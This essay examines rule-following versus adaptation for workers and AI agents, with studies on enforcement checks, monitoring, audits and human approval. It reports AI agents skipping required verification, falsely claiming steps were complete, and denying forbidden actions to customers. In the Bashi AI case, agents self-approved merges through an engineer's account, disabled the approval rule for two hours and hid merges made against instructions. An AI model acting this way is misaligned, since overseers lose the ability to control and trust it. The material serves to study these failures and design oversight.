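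People often can't tell in advance whether they should follow a rule or adapt it. In 1998, the pilots of a passenger aircraft near Halifax, Canada, noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. The captain looks too rigid in hindsight, but the pilots didn't know how bad the fire was or whether a hurried landing would succeed. If they had skipped the checklists and crashed on the runway, people might have blamed them for breaking the rules.

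Dekker calls this a double bind, because people can fail to adapt when they should, or adapt unsuccessfully. Stricter enforcement makes failure to adapt more likely, since people wait for more evidence before they depart from a rule. Giving people more freedom without developing their skill makes unsuccessful adaptation more likely. One way to develop this skill is "controlled shedding", in which an airline trains pilots to drop some tasks before others when they are overloaded. FonCSI, a French foundation for industrial safety, held a seminar in 2022 on how to combine safety through compliance with safety through the expertise of frontline workers.

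### What happens when workers follow every rule

Workers in a labour dispute sometimes put pressure on their employer through a work-to-rule, in which they keep working but follow every rule to the letter. The work then slows down or stops.

Suppose a refund desk has one worker and receives 60 requests a day. With the usual shortcuts, a refund takes 8 minutes, so the worker finishes all 60 in an eight-hour day. The full procedure takes 12 minutes, which leaves time for only 40. After five days of following it, 100 customers are waiting, although nobody has broken a rule. The shop could pay for 50% more working time or decide officially which steps may be skipped. Until it does one or the other, the worker has to choose the shortcuts, and the manager can blame the worker if one goes wrong.

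Dekker describes a similar arrangement in aircraft maintenance. Mechanics may lack the right tools or parts, or have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults for its next flight. They improvise, teach one another their methods and keep unofficial manuals. When they sign off a job, they mean that they got it done despite the obstacles, but their supervisors take the signature as proof that they followed the procedure. As long as nothing goes wrong, the supervisors have no reason to question that assumption.

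An AI agent that takes its instructions literally could create the same backlog without a dispute if it passes every case they don't cover to a supervisor. The shop would soon find out how many of these cases its workers used to settle on their own.

### How far a routine can stretch

*Walking the tightrope*, Balzarin's doctoral thesis, examines how people learn the limits of a routine. Balzarin, a former intern at the Peggy Guggenheim Collection, a museum in Venice, observed the interns there for four and a half months. Almost 30 interns work as guards, give art talks and staff the front office. Some leave and others arrive every month, so newcomers work alongside people with only slightly more experience.

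Balzarin uses the term "tolerance interval" for how far people can stretch a routine before it collapses. The interval comes from experience and can shift between performances, as interns deviate from the routine and deal with the consequences. Interns also monitor one another, which helps maintain the routine when no supervisor is checking.

We can't tell from a single museum how wide the tolerance interval is elsewhere. A routine can also survive while failing at its purpose. NASA's engineers kept accepting more damage to the space shuttle's rubber O-rings, and launches continued until Challenger broke apart. A refund desk that stopped checking the policy might run more smoothly than before. The tolerance interval describes what a routine can withstand, which may be more than an organisation should allow. An AI agent that keeps nothing between sessions can't learn from experience what the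 routine can withstand, so the shop has to write the limits down.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

AI developers face the same choice when they decide how literally a model should take its instructions. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that a model has to understand what people intend and value to decide sensibly when its instructions don't cover a case, but that it should still do what people want and accept their oversight.

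Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises this as grasping what people want instead of following instructions word for word. But OpenAI also warns against taking this too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its criticism of both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. The model should point out consequences that the person may have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. OpenAI wants models to apply the same approach to instructions from developers and in the Spec itself.

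*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which an AI agent pays bills automatically but asks the user before paying one with changed bank details. An instruction to pay all bills would literally cover this payment, but the new details could be a sign of fraud. Under the Spec, preferences that a model infers from context never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. A model also shouldn't store a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. A refund agent that followed this principle would not turn one customer's exemption from the identity check into a general rule.

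OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The bill example may be one of these, since few users would mind being asked. It would be harder if the user were unreachable and the supplier were about to cut off the electricity.

### The case for taking instructions literally

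OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the revision, argues that even very capable models need explicit rules. Several of its reasons favour staying close to the text, but it doesn't argue for blind obedience, since OpenAI wants models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

Explicit rules make behaviour more predictable, so that two customers with the same broken lamp get the same answer. They also help accountability because people can compare what a model did with what its developer intended. If a refund agent may do whatever it thinks the shop would want, the shop can't easily show that a particular refund was wrong. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Human workers have this problem too, but they can pick up more from colleagues. An AI agent's misjudgment may also affect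 more customers than one worker's would, because the agent may repeat it in every session.

A wrong guess can also do serious damage. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the cost of an error should affect the decision. Suppose a rule tells a refund agent to hold a payment for a day, and the agent estimates a probability *p* that the rule doesn't fit this customer. An unnecessary delay costs the shop €2 in goodwill, a question to the supervisor costs €1, and a wrong payment costs €80. The expected costs are:

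- **Follow the rule:** 2*p*
- **Ask the supervisor:** 1
- **Pay at once:** 80 × (1 − *p*)

Asking is cheaper than following the rule if *p* is above 50%. Paying at once is cheaper than asking only if *p* is above 98.75%. If the shop can reverse a wrong payment at a total cost of €4, this second threshold drops to 75%. An agent should therefore need much more confidence to depart from a rule when it can't undo the result. The calculation assumes accurate estimates, and an overconfident agent would depart too often. Some models in AlShikh's tests silently overrode clear instructions, which is a reason not to assume that agents have good judgment.

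### Four questions about a single departure

These arguments suggest four questions for judging a departure, based on what the worker or AI agent could have known at the time:

1. **Purpose:** Did the departure still achieve what the rule is for?
2. **Reversibility:** Could somebody undo the step if it turned out to be wrong?
3. **Authority:** Did the worker or agent have permission to depart from the rule?
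4. **Reporting:** Did they report the departure when they made it?

A rule's purpose matters more than its exact wording. Doing checks too early, as the surgical teams in Copenhagen did, could defeat the purpose of the sponge count but perhaps not that of the position check. People can judge this only if they know why the rule exists, which is another reason to record its purpose.

Even an agent with authority to depart from a procedure should report the departure to others who rely on it. The helicopter crews over Iraq had permission to enter the zone early, but nobody told the fighter pilots, who relied on the original rule. Authority should count for less in an emergency, when there may be no time to ask for permission, than at a refund desk, where the customer can nearly always wait for an answer.

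### Two refunds without a policy check

The policy check is there to prevent the shop from paying refunds it doesn't owe. Suppose an AI agent skips it in two cases.

In the first case, a customer returns a jacket. The agent has already paid several jacket refunds in the same session and goes straight from the order check to the payment. It pays by bank transfer, which the shop can't reverse, and its closing message lists all five steps as complete. An auditor later finds that the shop owed the refund.

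In the second case, a manufacturer has recalled a lamp. The shop's refund policy doesn't mention recalls, but management has added a notice to every affected order promising a full refund whatever the lamp's age or condition. The agent's instructions let it skip a check if a written decision from management already settles the question, so it skips the policy check and notes in the case record that it did so because of the recall notice. It schedules the payment for the next day so a supervisor can still cancel it.

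| Question | Jacket | Recalled lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No: the agent didn't know whether the shop owed the refund | Yes: the notice settled this |
| Reversibility | No | Yes, until the next day |
| Authority | No | Yes, under its instructions |
| Reporting | No: it falsely listed the check as complete | Yes, with the reason |

In the jacket case, the shop should correct the practice and keep the written procedure as it is. The refund was right only by luck, and an agent taking the same shortcut would also refund jackets bought in a final sale. In the lamp case, the shop should change the procedure so that a recall notice replaces the policy check for the affected orders, and keep the check for all others.

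A conformance score would rank these two cases in the wrong order. The jacket refund has a fitness of about 0.89, because one step is missing. If the software logs the agent's note about the lamp as an event, the lamp refund has one missing step and one extra step, so its fitness is 1 − 2/10, or 0.80. A shop that judged its AI agents or workers by this score would penalise them for reporting.

Other cases call for both remedies. If the agent had handled the lamp in the same way but left no note, the text would need the same change, but the shop would also have to correct the agent's failure to report. Otherwise it might never learn about the next gap in its policy.

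## Do automatic checks work better than written rules?

The shop could add a sentence to its AI agent's instructions telling it not to refund jackets without a policy check, or it could program the payment system to block those refunds. The automatic check is usually more reliable, provided that code can test the rule and the rule is right. But many rules can't be tested in code, and an automatic check applies a wrong rule as strictly as a right one.

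### Five options in order of strength

The options differ in how much they rely on the agent's cooperation. The table shows each one applied to the rule "check the policy before paying", from weakest to strongest.

| Option | At the refund desk | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The instructions contain the rule | Nothing | Any violation |
| Reminder triggered by code | When the agent opens an order, software adds the rule to its context | The event that triggers the reminder | Whether the agent acts on it |
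| Delivery one step at a time | Software releases the payment step after the agent reports the result of the policy check | Whether the agent has reported a result | Whether the report is true |
| Check on the finished work | Software examines the whole case before closing it | Every recorded action and the final result | Unrecorded steps; it also comes too late to stop a payment |
| Block before the action | The payment system refuses to pay until the log contains a policy check | The proposed payment and everything logged before it | Later steps, and whether the agent applied the policy correctly |

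Reminders and blocks usually run from hooks, points where outside code can step in. *SkillSentry* (2026) lists three: before an action, after its result comes back and before the agent stops. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that appears only in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request.

A check on finished work can be as strong as a block if nothing takes effect until the work passes. Software projects can arrange this easily, because a change to the code does no harm before the project accepts it. The shop can check a bank transfer this way only if it delays the transfer.

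### The same method as text and as a process

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) compared a written method with an enforced one for coding agents fixing real software bugs. The method was to make the smallest change that works and leave unrelated files alone. In some runs the agents had no method, and in others they had it in the prompt. In a third set, a language model also inspected each fix and sent it back if it broke the method, for up to four attempts.

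In the largest sample, 191 bugs, the agent fixed 50.3% without the method, 50.3% with the method in the prompt, and 67.0% with inspection and retries. Across all four samples, the fix rate was 14 to 20 percentage points higher with inspection and retries than with the prompt alone. These figures measure how many bugs the agent fixed, not how closely it followed the method. The inspected agent also had more attempts, and the study didn't test retries without inspection, so part of the gain may come from the retries.

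Inspection only helps an agent that can act on the inspector's complaints. With a much weaker model, inspection no longer beat the prompt. The model fixed 9% of the bugs without the method, 19% with the prompt and 14% with inspection.

More specific written rules can still make a large difference. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) rewrote informal business procedures to specify the tool for each step, the thresholds for decisions and the exceptions. The share of correct answers from one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83%. Just adding words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" had almost no effect. A capable coding agent may already know that small fixes are good, but it can't guess which tool a company wants it to use.

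### Delivering a procedure one step at a time

Schabert and Peters then tested whether it matters how an agent receives the rewritten procedure. In 15,475 runs, four models carried out procedures from 13 areas of business. The models either had the whole procedure in the prompt or received it one step at a time from a server, which released the next step after the model reported on the previous one.

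The most striking results came from "know your business", where the agent verifies business customers. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed verification. The paper describes these runs as using no verification tools, but its measure counts any run that used fewer than half of the expected tools. With single steps, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. Across 12 areas, correct answers of this kind fell from 2.1–4.5% of all runs to 0.2–0.3%.

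To exclude such answers, the researchers calculate "grounded" accuracy:

grounded accuracy = runs that were correct and followed the process / all runs

A run "followed the process" if it used at least half of the expected tools. The order of the steps, the data the agent entered and its use of the results don't count. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, shows why the researchers divide by all runs:

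| Ministral 3 8B | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs that followed the process | 75.9% | 94.7% |
| Correct answers among those runs | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| Grounded accuracy | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it. Accuracy among the runs that followed the process fell because those runs now included hard cases that the model had previously abandoned or guessed at. Looking only at the middle row would suggest that step-by-step delivery had made the model worse.

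For the three larger models, grounded accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly, and ordinary accuracy dropped by 2.5 to 4.7 points. In the customer-verification tasks, DeepSeek originally gave 73 correct answers, 36 of them without following the process. With single steps, it gave 35 correct answers and followed the process for all of them. It stopped taking shortcuts but did not give more verified correct answers. Kimi K2.5 improved from 37 verified correct answers to 54.

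An agent that receives a procedure one step at a time cannot look ahead, change the order or use a later step to correct an earlier mistake. This matters little for a checklist, but a lot for a procedure with many branches. Delivering single steps lowered grounded accuracy by an average of 21.6 points in video classification, but raised it by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic, where the models had often ignored the procedure. It also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

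Shortcuts nearly disappeared partly because the server withholds the next step until the model reports. But under a stricter standard that requires every expected tool, conformance fell for two of the larger models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. The researchers had also corrected the procedures using records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks, which may have favoured the step-by-step method.

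### Turning an instruction file into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts instruction files into automatic checks. If a file forbids the command "npm run compile", for example, a check intercepts that command and tells the agent which rule it broke. Other checks examine the code the agent has written. ContextCov produced 788 checks for 12 software projects, using instruction files that a language model had compiled from the projects' existing documents.

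An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 bug fixes. With the instruction file alone, 67.0% of its finished changes broke no rule, compared with 88.3% with the checks and up to five rounds of feedback. The share of bugs it fixed also rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3%.

The evidence for improved compliance is partly circular, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and measured the result. The checks also produced false alarms. When Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of a sample of the reported violations.

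Sharma also reports a compliance rate of only 50.3% when a language model reviewed the changes instead. This figure is doubtful because the paper gives the same result, 151 clean changes out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations, for both the code checks and the reviewer's own complaints. Two different tests are unlikely to match so exactly, and one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

### Rules about the order of actions

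Many procedural rules concern order. *AgentLTL* expresses them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or until something else. At the refund desk, one such rule is: "Don't pay a customer before successfully verifying that customer's identity." In symbols:

∀c: ¬pay(c) **W** verified(c)

Here ∀c means "for every customer c", and ¬ means "not". The "weak until" operator, **W**, requires the left side to hold until the right side becomes true, or for the whole case if that never happens. If a customer hangs up before the identity check, there is no violation as long as the agent doesn't pay. The ordinary "until" would count this case as a violation because it requires the verification to happen eventually.

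Without the *c*, verifying one customer would permit payments to everyone else in the session. If "verified" only meant that the agent had run the identity check, a failed check would also permit the payment.

Before each payment, software can add the proposed payment to the trace and test the rule. If the payment breaks the rule, nothing that the agent does later can repair the violation, so the software can safely conclude that it should block the payment. A rule that requires a notification after every payment is different:

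**G**(pay → **F** notify)

**G** means "always" and **F** means "at some later point". Software can only test this rule after the case closes, because until then the agent may still notify the customer.

The researchers tested their checks on seven models, using artificial tasks with up to 50 tool calls. When software blocked a violating call and explained why, compliance improved for five models. For Gemma 4 31B, the weighted share of satisfied rules rose from 0.79 to 0.96. The agent could override the block by repeating the identical call, so this version was closer to a firm warning. Under a stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, three of the seven models did worse than when the software didn't intervene. The researchers attribute this to the models having no chance to recover.

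Simple rules about the order of steps may not need automatic checks. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had four fairly small models handle customers of a simulated bank. In each of two set-ups without built-in checks, the models broke none of these rules in 144 relevant conversations. But in every set-up, they mishandled about 30% of cases where a customer wanted to withdraw from a credit agreement, usually because they had to count the days since signing.

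Huyut also had a second copy of the model review each action before it took effect. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations, but the reviewer didn't help with the withdrawal cases, plausibly because it made the same mistakes with dates. The obvious remedy would be code that counts the days, which the experiment didn't include. A shop with a 14-day refund period should use code for this calculation rather than rely on either copy of the model.

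A check also has to read the log of actions to find some violations. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's study, the agent carried out a forbidden action and told the customer that it hadn't.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested checks that ran before an agent changed an airline's or a shop's database. Without the checks, the agent made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations, and adding them did not significantly reduce that rate. This was probably because the checks read a summary that omitted facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had logged in. They therefore rejected valid requests too. With the right information, blocking can help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocks raised task success when they prevented changes that the agent could not have repaired.

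### Six weeks of failures in one collection of documents

These experiments tested agents on short, separate tasks, whereas Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked one set of rules and checks in daily use for six weeks, from 4 September to 15 October 2026. Three AI agent tools edited a personal collection of documents and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could happen again, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded it and added a written rule or a check.

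Stale documentation was the largest group among the 118 recorded failures, with 48 cases, followed by agents stating wrong facts, with 20. But 35 of the 48 came from audits on a single day. Without those 35, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures, so its share depends heavily on how hard people look for it.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 failures with a written rule and to 38 with code, and only corrected the document or record in the other 57. The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not in 8. For the remaining 71, the records didn't show whether it recurred, or less than a week had passed. The records therefore can't show whether checks last longer than written rules, but they do show that each check against stale text solved only a narrow problem. Within one to nine days, another kind of outdated statement turned up, such as a wrong count or the name of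 a retired script.

The checks also caused problems. One that blocked destructive commands stopped a harmless edit that quoted such a command. A program meant to keep agents from editing outdated copies sometimes created conflicts between files while the agents were working.

#### How much stale text an audit finds

Once a month, an AI agent audited the documents by comparing them with the files and their history. To test the audit, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran it on a copy with 47 known stale statements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6% of them on average, Claude Opus 5.5 found 41.1%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 found 26.2%. Repeating an audit helps, since three Sonnet runs together found 63.8%. However, all nine runs across the three models missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct.

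The true rate may be lower, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 statements. The agents did better on 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted, finding 65% to 83% on average. They caught every wrong schedule, each of which was contradicted by another document, but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does. Anyone who tests an audit only with simple planted errors will probably overestimate how well it works.

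#### Replaying old failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 five tasks that had once gone wrong, three times without the later fix and three times with it. The table shows how often the failures came back.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Check on finished work | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
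| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Check on finished work | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved notes | Block before the action | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

Three of the four failures that the replays could test didn't return even without their fixes. The newer model may still need those fixes, though, because only the reversed decision tests what happens when a written rule is removed. In the cover-letter task, a written ban on long dashes stayed in place throughout. In the task with unsaved notes, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so there was nothing to block. A block against a rare but serious mistake may be worth keeping even if three runs pass without it.

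The table has missing entries because another written rule told agents to put off nonessential work when a deadline was close. The software used the real date, so old deadlines looked imminent, and Sonnet 5.5 declined 7 of the 30 runs. This spoiled part of the experiment, but it suggests that an agent can take a written rule very seriously.

Older models provided a little more evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 put a long dash in one letter and removed it after the check rejected the letter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the time in two of three runs, both with and without the written rule against doing so.

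All of this comes from one collection of documents, whose owner wrote the rules, chose the replays and judged the results. Three runs per condition are too few to show that a failure no longer happens. Even the clearest result, three failures out of three against none out of two, could be chance. The original mistakes happened with different models and tools from the replays, so a newer model isn't the only possible reason they didn't return. But all 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so an organisation could afford many more runs whenever it changes models.

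### Rules that code can't test

Sharma's 788 checks included 93 that needed a language model's judgment. These only issued warnings, because a mistaken block would stop legitimate work. Other rules seem precise but turn out to be ambiguous when someone has to program them. For example, pnpm is a tool for installing software, and Sharma's program enforces the rule "Use pnpm" by banning three similar tools throughout the project, although whoever wrote the rule may have had only one folder in mind.

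The rules that most need an automatic check may be the hardest to write one for. In the career-chatbot trial, Nepal and colleagues distinguished countable rules, such as a limit on reply length, from rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable. Changing the countable rules changed the chatbot's behaviour, but changing some of the rules about manner had little effect. A refund desk could easily check whether every message contains an order number, but it would have more trouble checking whether the agent had treated an upset customer fairly.

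### Checks that go stale

A check can become outdated just like a written instruction. Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 14 days to 30 and updates the agent's instructions but not the payment system. The agent will correctly approve a refund on day 20, and the system will reject it. Telling the agent which source to trust when two disagree won't help, because the system will block the refund whatever the agent decides.

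Sharma's program reduces this risk by generating new checks when somebody edits the instruction file. If nobody edits the file, however, the old checks keep enforcing outdated rules. Sharma argues that this is useful because people will correct a rule when it blocks legitimate work. That is plausible for checks that are too strict, but if the shop shortens the refund period, the old check will allow refunds that it should stop, and no error will reveal the problem. Recording the reason for each check and a date to review it would help whether the check is too strict or too lenient.

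Schabert and Peters found a similar problem in a warehouse procedure that they excluded from their main results. A faulty barcode tool gave the wrong answer in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it received one step at a time and used the tool as instructed. It scored 57% with the whole procedure in the prompt, because it ignored the tool and read the answer from the input data. Enforcing the procedure lowered the score but made the fault easier to find.

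*AgentLTL* points out that stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. If a check stops an agent after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, the next agent may pay the customer again. A check that stops an agent therefore needs a safe next step, such as passing the case to a person with a note of what has already been done.

### Following the steps without achieving their purpose

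An agent can satisfy every check and still defeat the purpose of a rule. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes an agent that changes a program without establishing that the change is necessary, even though it breaks no policy and uses its tools in the required order. At the refund desk, the agent might open the policy page and still refund a jacket from a final sale.

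The shop can reduce this problem by checking the refund decision instead of whether the agent opened the policy. Before releasing the money, the payment system could check whether the jacket was in a final sale and whether the customer returned it in time, and block the refund if it broke either rule. This works only for the parts of the policy that depend on recorded facts. If the policy excludes damage the customer caused, somebody still has to look at the jacket.

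## Do monitoring, audits and human approval keep practice in line?

Code can't determine whether a customer damaged a jacket, so a refund desk still depends partly on people. The shop can monitor its workers and AI agents, audit their work, or require a person to approve each payment. Field studies show that monitoring and well-designed audits change behaviour, though the gains can fade. Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time looks much less reliable, because people approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones.

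### Badges that record hand-washing

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined what happens when hospitals start monitoring each caregiver's hand hygiene. It followed 71 hospital units for up to three and a half years. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges, as in the same researchers' earlier study, which found that hospital staff clean their hands less often towards the end of a shift. The units started monitoring at different times over three years, which helped to separate its effect from general trends in hygiene (Staats and colleagues, 2015 conference summary).

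With monitoring, compliance rose from about 40% to about 55% on average, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). Units that were already doing better before monitoring gained more from it than units that needed more improvement.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that hand-washing kept improving until the twentieth month, then declined. After three years it was back at the level of the first month of monitoring, still well above the level before monitoring began. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to cancel the whole gain, but this extends the trend far beyond their data.

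Some units stopped using the badges, typically after about a year, when the budget ran out. Dispenser counters left in place showed that compliance in these units then fell to about 44%, slightly below the 46% or so recorded before monitoring. The staff had clearly not formed a lasting habit. In WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai suggests that fear of punishment had replaced the caregivers' own motivation, so they had neither once the badges were gone, but adds that the researchers had no data to test this. Staff may also have concluded that management no longer cared. The evidence comes from only about a dozen units.

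The data came from the company that sold the badges, and the researchers didn't visit the hospitals or study how managers used the reports, so part of the gain may come from feedback, targets or competitions between units. How people use the records matters most for an AI agent, because recording its refunds doesn't change how it handles later ones unless somebody uses the traces to correct its instructions, tools or model. The people who read the traces can also lose interest over the years, as the caregivers did.

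### Inspections and workplace injuries

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar uninspected ones. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the true reduction could plausibly be from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs.

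The researchers counted compensation claims and did not observe whether workers followed safety rules. An inspection could prevent injuries by making workers more careful or by getting the employer to repair a dangerous machine, which would help even if nobody's habits changed.

The inspector chose workplaces at random, but the comparison was not fully random. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn the inspected workplaces, so they looked for similar firms themselves, according to a U.S. Department of Labor review of the study. The review rates the causal evidence as moderate.

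The same team later analysed a real lottery for inspections among 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that over four years the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work, a result just short of statistical significance. This probably understates the effect of inspections, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and inspectors visited 24% of the others within the next three years. The team's final paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, which suggests that inspections help modestly.

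### Frequency, warning and independence

Inspecting more often doesn't help much if inspectors go to the wrong places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an Indian environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of industrial plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly. When the regulator decided for itself where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

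Timing may also matter. Inspections halted the decay at drug plants, which suggests repeating them before practice has slipped too far. In *Effect of intermittent deployment of an electronic monitoring system*, a Toronto hospital monitored hand-washing for three four-week periods at six-month intervals. According to Becker's ASC, dispenser use rose when monitoring was on and declined as monitoring continued, but each new period ended the decline. The study covered a single nursing unit, so it can't establish the best interval.

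A Danish trial found no benefit from using surprise visits to see hospitals' normal practice. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), 23 hospitals expected an inspection on a particular date, but inspectors arrived about three months early at 12 of them. The researchers had expected these early visits to reveal twice as many shortcomings. Both groups of hospitals met the standards in about 96% of ratings, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

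Even the hospitals that knew the date may have had little reason to prepare, though, because the trial's results were confidential and did not affect accreditation. Advance warning could make much more difference where an inspection can close a plant or cost a manager a bonus.

The evidence on auditor independence is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Some audits cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors had not taken all of them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had a second team recheck a random 20% of their readings, and in the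 second year tied their pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most. For the refund desk, the results are a reason not to let the team that runs the AI agent choose who reviews the agent's traces, and to have somebody recheck the reviewer's work.

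### How carefully people approve an AI agent's actions

An approval step should stop a mistake before it happens if the approver is paying attention. Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that doesn't ask for approval.

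A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97. Testing whether people notice the other three requires knowing which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain this decline, but testers who click through quickly may also see more requests.

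A language model that checks each action in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to justify making this check the default in its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own files. The commands were also easy to recognise as dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of an agent going too far, the automated check missed 17%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

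People review larger proposals more critically. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of single actions. Rejecting a plan may only mean preferring another approach, but it shows that the user read it. A supervisor who has to confirm 60 payments a day will probably start approving them without checking. The same supervisor might look properly at three unusual refunds, or at a proposed rule for handling all damaged lamps.

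### Approvals that an AI agent submitted

A company's records can also show human approvals that no human gave. Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, builds loan-analysis software. It required someone other than the author to approve each change before the team merged it into the main version of the program. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Adam Manji, the company's technical lead, compared its GitHub records with the saved transcripts of AI agents' sessions.

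Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges into the main version between 3 and 16 October 2026 formally satisfied the rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. In 57 of these 71, the change also showed signs of being an AI agent's work, although GitHub showed one person approving another person's work.

The share of merges made without any human judgment is unknown. In some of the 71 cases an agent passed on Manji's decision, and in others Manji left the decision to the agent, but Manji kept no record of which cases were which. One of the two engineers who approved the other 192 merges also used AI agents to read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings before posting.

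The agents could also switch off the rule they worked under, because they used an account with administrator rights. On 25 September, one agent session exempted administrators from the rule. It and its helpers then merged nine changes without approval before restoring the rule about two hours later. In August, an agent merged two changes despite written instructions to do research and take no action, and it didn't mention the merges in its report.

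Other approvals were real but didn't apply to the version that was merged. On 14 October, an agent took 58 seconds to merge seven connected changes into working branches, which the rule didn't cover. Each merge altered the next change in the chain, so six of the approvals were for versions that no longer existed. Two days later, an engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure first. GitHub has no conditional approval, and both changes were merged without the fix.

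The evidence comes from one small company, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with AI assistance. But any organisation that lets AI agents use employees' accounts could have the same problem without noticing it.

### What an approval must record

For an approval to be evidence that a person agreed to an action, somebody else must later be able to establish five things. At the refund desk, they would be:

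- **Who decided.** The supervisor approves from a personal account that no AI agent can use. A note by the agent that "the supervisor agreed" is only the agent's claim.
- **What they approved.** The record names the customer, the amount and the bank account. If any of these changes, the approval lapses.
- **When they approved it.** The time must be before the payment.
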